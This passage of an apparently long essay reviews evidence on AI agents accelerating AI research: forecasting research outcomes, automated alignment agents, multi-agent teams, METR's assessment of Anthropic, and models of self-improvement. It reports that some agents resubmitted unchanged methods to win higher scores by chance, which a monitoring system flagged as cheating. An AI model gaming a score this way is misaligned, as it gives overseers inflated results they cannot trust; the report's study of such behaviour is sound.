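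Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so it measures whether a model agrees with experts. A model is marked wrong if it picks the experiment that would have taught the experts more when they preferred the other one. If the experts' preferences do not predict results, a model could match them on TASTE and still choose experiments badly.

### Judgement tested against results

There is some evidence that reviewers' judgments of research ideas predict results poorly. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested 43 ideas for language-model research that reviewers had already scored as written proposals. People had written 19 of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The experimenters randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed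 the papers without knowing whether a person or the agent had written each idea.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas before researchers tried them, but lost that lead afterward. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but that difference could be due to chance. It is statistically significant only if the 181 reviews are treated as independent, which they are not, because each project received four or five reviews.

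Scores for the written proposals were mostly only weakly correlated with scores given after the results were in, which is the more worrying finding for a laboratory that has to choose among proposals. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting as proposals tended to excite them less once they saw the results. Newer models may well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but there is little reason to think human reviewers have become better at judging proposals since then.

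The final scores in that study were still opinions, although informed by experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results instead. They collected pairs of methods that published papers had compared, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and tested whether language models could predict which method did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After it was trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for searching earlier papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

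The untrained models may not have been purely guessing, even though they scored about 50%. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored about 25%.

They also asked 25 language-model researchers, in groups of five, to judge 45 of the harder pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair, far less than a laboratory would spend on a major decision. Individual experts sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, which is little evidence of a shared understanding of what works, since random guessing in groups of five would produce 69%.

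The team checked whether the system had learned to recognise winners by how papers describe them. A model could do well by always picking the newer idea, because researchers seldom publish a method that loses to the old one, but this system's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won. The team also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring mathematically complex ideas. Accuracy averaged 81% when the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% when it did not, so the system may use such features but does not depend on them.

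The cleanest test used 33 pairs based on unpublished projects, whose results could not have been in the training data. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If the true accuracy is around 64% on randomly chosen pairs, the correlation ρ between forecasts and results would be about 0.4 in the simple model of research taste. That would be good enough for an initial screening of a long list of proposals.

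*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models can also learn to predict which research ideas will succeed. After training on results from public leaderboards, they matched or beat much larger general-purpose models, but the paper's experiments were not enough to measure how much such a forecaster would help researchers who use it to shorten a list of ideas.

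These results suggest that an AI reviewer improves more from seeing which ideas worked than from greater general ability. In TASTE, by contrast, examples of expert preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A large laboratory has better training material than outsiders because its records include failed experiments that never became papers. None of these studies tested whether a model can predict which small-scale gains will persist in a much larger run.

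### Many short attempts or one long one

If ideas are this hard to judge in advance, a laboratory could instead use AI labour to try as many as possible. METR published an early test of this approach, RE-Bench, in 2024. It compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, each scored automatically.

With two hours in total for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The agents used longer budgets mainly to make more attempts, of which the best one counted, while a person could keep improving one solution for eight hours.

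Newer models have overturned that ranking, but how the agents used their time still matters. Making many attempts and keeping the best is an easy way to use extra AI labour, as long as the best attempt can be identified.

### Five agents and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the safety problem of finding training methods that would make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each kind of behaviour for up to 48 hours.

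Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five then repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents posted their results and code to a common forum, and a leaderboard ranked every method, so they could build on one another's work.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these percentages, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of three gaps scores 20%, whereas the ordinary average is 28%. The program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

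The top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to exploit the scoring. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They averaged 2.5 years of experience and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

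Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents got a score after every attempt. Each problem also had about 150 agent methods but only about four human ideas. Even if the scores of human and agent ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Some of that lead would come from measurement noise.

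The result is better evidence about how much it costs to search for ideas. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the chips for training. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so one idea could cost up to $1,200. When attempts are this cheap and a program can score them, it hardly matters whether the average agent idea is as good as the average human one.

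Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not help either. In 30 runs with such an idea, which they could later abandon, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Both groups began with the same survey of published human work, so the result suggests that the literature already contains enough good starting points for well-studied problems with a clear score, not that human ideas are useless.

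The agents also lacked variety, as one would expect from copies of one model. On one problem, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and on another, 95% did. Yet scores kept rising while diversity stayed flat or fell slightly, so refining a known technique was evidently enough here. When the team made agents propose more unusual methods on two of the problems, benchmark results were at least as good. In separate simulated conversations, the unusual method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

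The experiment did not vary the number of agents, so it gives no estimate of the parallelisation penalty λ. The closest test prevented the five agents from reading each other's results. On one problem, this lowered the share of the gap they closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. In a similar test, removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system's score differed by six percentage points between the two tests, about as much as sharing results seemed to add. Sharing results probably helps, but these tests are not enough to estimate by how much.

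The monitoring system also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". More agents would produce more lucky scores, so a laboratory that runs thousands of them needs to retest its highest-scoring methods even if no agent cheats deliberately.

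In an early trial closer to a laboratory's real work, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could write training data but not invent training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The unfinished model had already received some safety training, and the trial measured only those ten problems, so the agent is far from replacing the people who do this work.

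### When extra agents get in the way

Chen and colleagues' agents worked on separate attempts, which is easier than finishing one piece of work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator, some debated, some did both, and in others the agents worked separately before a program joined their answers. Each team had about the same total number of reasoning steps as the single agent.

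| Task | Success rate of single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, and they average −0.3% across all tasks and teams. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Making an object in Minecraft requires steps done in sequence. In one example, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

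Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less to gain and the overhead of coordination remained. This is only a rough rule, since one kind of team did slightly better on the office tasks, where the single agent already did well. Their full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance on cases not used to fit it.

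None of the six tasks is AI research, and the teams had at most four agents. The average of −0.3% measures the effect of dividing a fixed amount of work among more agents. A laboratory that adds agents usually also gives them extra compute, so the average does not show that adding agents is useless.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in larger teams that built web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and used more as the team grew beyond that. Token use is a measure of cost and does not show whether the larger teams built better applications or finished sooner.

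The agents that worked separately did worst in five of Kim and colleagues' six tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents also worked on separate methods, but got good results. One difference is that Kim and colleagues used a program that joined the answers together without comparing them, so a good answer could get lost among bad ones. Chen and colleagues used a program that scored every method and selected the best.

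### Research without an automatic score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that no program can score. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers, both submitted to the leading conference NeurIPS, for one research question each. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips to write its own paper on each question. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers.

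The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a software bug or a longer deadline. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own.

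Even so, the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then written up the negative results. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no good solution existed, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

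The agents could get feedback from AI reviewers at any time. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they needed to redesign the study. This doesn't show that AI reviewers can already recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

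More labour would probably not have saved these papers, because both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the most promising one properly. It did find a realistic dataset, whereas the earlier agent had mostly worked without one.

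Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The study's leaders openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they could not test Anthropic's strongest model. No person attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had months. The failures are still informative, because the agents gave up on promising work when they had time and money left.

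### Why automatic scores favour parallel search

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success. Five agents that each make one independent attempt have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 150 agents have a 95% chance. If a program can reliably score every attempt, the laboratory can keep a success and discard the failures, losing only the compute they used.

Now suppose a reviewer has to find the successes, and accepts 90% of them but also 10% of the failures. Of 150 attempts, about three succeed and 147 fail, so the reviewer accepts roughly three good results and fifteen bad ones. An accepted result has only about a 16% chance of being right. Making 1,500 attempts would not raise that chance, but would give the laboratory ten times as many results to check.

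Careful checking also takes scarce expert time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each review took days and needed an expert on the exact question. A laboratory that put 100 agents on one open-ended question would need hundreds of days of expert time to judge their papers with the same care. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome in safety research, where people and agents could miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong answer.

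Much of a laboratory's work on efficiency can be scored. An optimiser, for example, can be judged by whether it lowers the loss for the same compute. Agents have made progress on such problems, as in the public training contest that produced Muon. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier AI development is like this and how much depends on open-ended research. People also have to design scores that reward the right thing. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, failed to generalise from a single benchmark.

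The number of ideas that agents can try also depends on the cost of each test. Training for 150 of Chen and colleagues' methods takes about 75 hours on a single chip, but 150 near-frontier experiments at $10 million each would cost $1.5 billion. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow on safety problems that appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, because each experiment takes so long. Agents could not try everything in such cases, so they would still need to judge ideas in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI forecasters to predict which methods will work, so that researchers run only the most promising long experiments.

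## Observed results of adding AI agents to research

Small tests cannot show what happens to a whole laboratory once agents help with most of its work. The best-documented case of such a laboratory is Anthropic, where METR worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

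In an account quoted by the blogger thezvi, METR says its researchers interviewed about 15 key staff and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures on algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to KSL, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

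The central result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project shared this view.

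METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see the benchmark result, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest, including why it thinks AI caused the acceleration. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. There is some reason to trust METR, because it had publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report a few months earlier and, according to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

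### How firm is the 1.9?

The estimate depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

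From the released models alone, thezvi thinks one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. A single jump and a lasting acceleration can look the same for a year. For example, a company that normally gains 10 points a year, but gains 9 more from one lucky discovery, ends that year 19 points up, then returns to gaining 10 a year. In thezvi's reading, the unreleased models rule out the single-jump explanation.

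The apparent speedup also depends on the comparison period. METR says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 13 points a year, a gain of 19 is only 1.5 times as fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on the rest of a researcher's job.

These uncertainties make it hard to say whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

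In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the data could not support the distinction that the public wording suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

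### Twelve times per person, twice per company

In October, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and swapping it for technical staff who work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls that very unlikely. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as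 valuable in March 2026, though respondents did not have Anthropic's latest internal models.

Even if the twelvefold figure were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because researchers still need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, twelve times the labour multiplies research effort by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. Models also improve from two sources, better algorithms and the larger amount of compute that laboratories train on each year. If each source used to supply half of the progress, and only algorithmic progress becomes 3.5 times as fast, total progress is (3.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 2.2 times the old rate.

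Cotra does this calculation in reverse. If progress has doubled while training compute has kept growing at its usual rate, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold rise in labour. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce still grows at roughly its old pace. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing to sustain progress at double speed.

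She says this fits the staff's own figure of twelve well, but METR's uncertainty about the acceleration makes the fit less impressive. The table uses the same equal weights and omits the correction for harder ideas.

| Total progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

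METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is thus compatible with AI multiplying research labour by about 3 to 25. The benchmark trend shows that poll answers as high as twelve are not absurd, but it does not confirm the polls.

Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring, no matter how many people it hired. In the Jones equation with λ = 0.4, matching a tenfold rise in everyone's speed would take about 316 times the staff.

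METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It said that its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and that it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the conclusion.

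METR's finding is compatible with the expectation of Forethought's interviewees that experiment compute would severely limit the gains from 900 times the labour. In the calculation above, twelve times the labour produces only 3.5 times the research effort because compute is limited, yet progress still speeds up.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace and other causes added 0.2. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, though METR saw signs that agents working alone would soon contribute more. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

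The 80% figure is for October 2026 and would have been lower a year earlier. METR thinks other causes played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without much help from AI.

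These accounts are consistent if human discoveries started the acceleration and AI then sustained it, which is how Cotra reads METR's report. Some of the later gains might also come from human discoveries, because a major discovery can keep improving results as a laboratory applies it to one model after another. METR may have ruled this out, but its reasons are among the material that Anthropic removed.

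### Do cheaper researchers bring more chips with them?

Tadepalli, who has also modelled how automated research could stall, objected on 28 November 2026 that some of the faster progress comes from extra compute. When AI makes research labour cheaper, a laboratory has reason to buy more chips for experiments to go with it.

A formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research can put numbers on this. (Greenblatt had himself expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.)

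research effort = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose labour rises tenfold and experiment compute fivefold. Labour multiplies effort by 10^0.55, or 3.5, and compute multiplies it by 5^0.45, or 2.1, for a combined factor of 7.3. To split the increase between them, we can take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Labour contributes 0.55 × ln 10 = 1.27 and compute contributes 0.45 × ln 5 = 0.72, so labour accounts for 64% of the increase on a log scale.

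| Rise in labour | Rise in experiment compute | Rise in research effort | Labour's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 3.5 times | 100% |
| 10 times | 2 times | 4.8 times | 80% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 7.3 times | 64% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 55% |

If labour and compute grow at the same rate, compute accounts for 45% of the growth in research output, and any estimate that ignored it would need a large correction. But under this formula, cheaper labour alone would not make the two grow at the same rate. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will spend 55% of its budget on labour and 45% on compute, whatever the prices. If AI cuts the price of labour to a tenth and the budget stays the same, the laboratory gets ten times the labour and the same amount of compute as before.

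The laboratory gets more compute only if it raises its budget. It may well do so, since each dollar now buys 3.5 times as much research. If it doubles its budget, it gets twenty times the labour and twice the compute, and compute's share of the credit is 16%. For that share to reach 45%, the laboratory would have to expand its budget enormously.

The objection is stronger if labour and compute are complements. Greenblatt's formula assumes σ = 1. If σ is 0.5, extra labour is much less useful without extra chips, so a laboratory with cheaper labour would move money towards compute even on a fixed budget. Starting from the same 55–45 split, if the price of labour fell tenfold, the laboratory would buy 60% more compute and about five times the labour, raising effort 2.6-fold. If it could not get more chips and spent the money on ten times the labour, effort would only double. If labour and compute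 are good substitutes, the laboratory would buy fewer chips. The published estimates of σ are too inconsistent to show which case applies.

Rising chip prices reduce the benefit of adding AI agents to research. If the price of compute doubles, a laboratory has to double its spending on experiments to run the same number. Agents run on chips too, so they become more expensive and save the laboratory less. Moving chips to research can also cost Anthropic revenue from customers.

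A laboratory can start using agents within weeks, but may wait a year or more for new chips. In the 12 months that METR studied, Anthropic could have responded quickly only by moving chips it already had, or by using capacity it had ordered because it expected agents to make it useful. Extra compute bought because of the agents may therefore contribute little at first and much more later.

### What AI caused and what it could do with the same chips

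If AI agents give a laboratory ten times the labour and it responds by buying ten times the experiment compute, research effort rises tenfold by Greenblatt's formula. With the agents but no extra compute, effort would have risen only 3.5-fold. AI still caused the whole tenfold increase if the laboratory would not have bought the extra chips without the agents.

Tadepalli's objection therefore does not refute METR's 80% as an answer to what caused the acceleration, since the agents' effects include the chips that Anthropic bought because of them. The objection does matter for predicting progress when agents multiply much faster than chips, because the 80% would then overstate what AI labour can do alone.

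AI should get no credit, however, for compute that Anthropic would have bought anyway. Going by the lowest figures consistent with its filing, the company's spending on research compute rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the amount of experiment compute rose as much, the formula implies that this alone doubled research effort.

However, research compute was already growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond that earlier trend can explain an acceleration. If experiment compute used to triple every year and then grew fivefold, the excess would multiply effort by about 1.26. If algorithms supply half of total progress, they have to improve about three times as fast to double it, so the excess compute would explain about a fifth of that threefold rise.

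METR's public conclusion rules out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute, so it leaves the size of the excess uncertain. The two could easily grow at different rates if a laboratory kept its largest runs on schedule while giving its researchers many more chips for tests.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement of 5 November that the company planned to publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Figures for experiment compute before and after October 2025 would best answer Tadepalli. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that an exact account of what drives the speedup could help others go faster, so Anthropic may not want to release those figures either.

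### Eight times the code

Code per person at Anthropic has risen eightfold. This rise is easier to measure than the rise in progress, but harder to interpret. Kwa inferred from it that researchers' output had more than doubled, assuming that each line is as good as the code people wrote before 2025 and no more verbose.

A simple example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose coding supplies a third of the value of research and combines with the other tasks as labour and compute do in Greenblatt's formula. Eight times as much code then doubles a researcher's output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output grows by a factor of about 1.6. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

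Kwa guesses that AI would double the pace of Anthropic's research and development once each researcher was about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Cotra's estimate of ten is much higher, mainly because she asks what it would take to double the improvement in the models, and part of that improvement comes from training compute. She also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Much of the difference between Kwa's and Cotra's figures therefore comes from what they mean by progress, rather than from disagreement about how useful AI is.

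### Who leads the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution by itself. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

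Anthropic rated its work using internal records, such as Slack messages. By August, 26% of its AI research was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or AL4. None was at AL5. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and a laboratory could automate a lot of it without finishing much sooner.

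If the 26% of work that AI leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, researchers are only 1.35 times as fast. For Cotra's tenfold gain, they would also have to do the remaining 74% of their work 7.4 times as fast. So if her estimate is right, most of the benefit must come from AI helping with tasks that people still direct. This is only a rough check, because the index covers the work Anthropic does today, which probably includes jobs that nobody would have bothered with before agents could do them.

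In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or nearly six for each of the 5,300 people the company employed at the end of September. Comparing the growth in the number of agents with the growth in progress would not reliably estimate λ, because the models also became more capable during the year. A better agent may replace several weaker ones, so the number of agents could even fall while their contribution grows.

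### Signs of acceleration elsewhere

OpenAI's results look less dramatic to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued in September 2026 that its models' performance on tasks from its real research had stayed flat. If he is right, rising benchmark scores may be weak evidence of progress on the work that matters most to a laboratory. The same doubt applies to METR's finding for Anthropic, because it covers well-specified tasks.

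Still, research can speed up while scores on a set of research tasks stay flat. The tasks that remain unsolved may be the ones that AI finds hardest, and a model can save researchers a lot of time on a task it cannot finish. Suppose a model used to do 30% of the work on a difficult bug and now does 80%, but a person still has to find the last error. The model scores zero both times, though the researcher's share of the work has fallen from 70% to 20%. Naam's argument is stronger against the claim that AI can take over research than against the claim that it makes researchers faster.

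Figures for the whole industry can suggest an acceleration where there is none. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. If one company has revenue of $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. An average of several laboratories' benchmark scores could mislead in the same way.

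Public discoveries are another source of evidence, and they need no redaction. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined how often people make discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, to see whether language models have raised the rate. The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that produced Muon, suits this comparison well because every entrant aims at the same target.

Minutes saved would be a poor measure of progress in that contest. Halving the original time of 45 minutes saved more than 22 minutes, while halving a record of 2.2 minutes saves only 66 seconds, so even a steady rate of improvement looks like a slowdown. Using percentages solves that problem, but dividing the credit between people and agents is harder. A person might invent a method that cuts the record by 2%, and an agent might cut another 3% a week later by tuning it. Counting records would give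 each of them one success, while counting time saved would give the agent more credit. Neither count would show how much the agent could have done without the invention, or how long people would have taken to do the tuning themselves.

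## Forecasting models: what each answer implies for the pace of progress

A laboratory that has doubled its pace may or may not keep speeding up. Suppose two laboratories each gained 10 ECI points in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The first had found a better way to train models, and it gains 20 points again in 2027. The second has models that help with research and get better at it every year, so it gains 40. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the two laboratories' scores through 2026.

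*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A new kind of model can raise the pace of progress once without leading to further increases.

A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth in METR's time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. A laboratory that raises reinforcement learning's share of compute from 1% to 50% gives it fifty times the compute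 without adding chips, but after that it can at most double the share. Improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores has not slowed so far, though the post's prediction also covers 2027.

### When progress feeds itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Automating all research would not guarantee this, because progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

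The condition for it follows from the Jones equation, with total research effort R in place of labour. Dividing both sides by A, the level of algorithmic efficiency, gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate = δ × A^(φ − 1) × R^λ

If effort is constant and φ is below 1, growth slows as efficiency rises. AI adds a loop that works the other way, because better algorithms produce better models, which add to research effort. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by a%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by b%. R then grows in proportion to A^(ab), and the growth rate in proportion to A^(φ − 1 + λab). Growth speeds up if that exponent is positive, which means:

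φ + λab > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, and the second is the feedback through AI capabilities. For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms has to raise research effort by more than 1.25%.

The same condition can be written as:

λ ÷ (1 − φ) × a × b > 1

This form is more useful because economists can estimate λ ÷ (1 − φ) from past growth. Cunningham and colleagues set this ratio to 1, since algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. From past models, they estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds the same amount. Doubling efficiency then adds 4.5 points. Progress keeps accelerating only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which means each point must raise it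 by more than about 15%, continuously compounded.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold gain.

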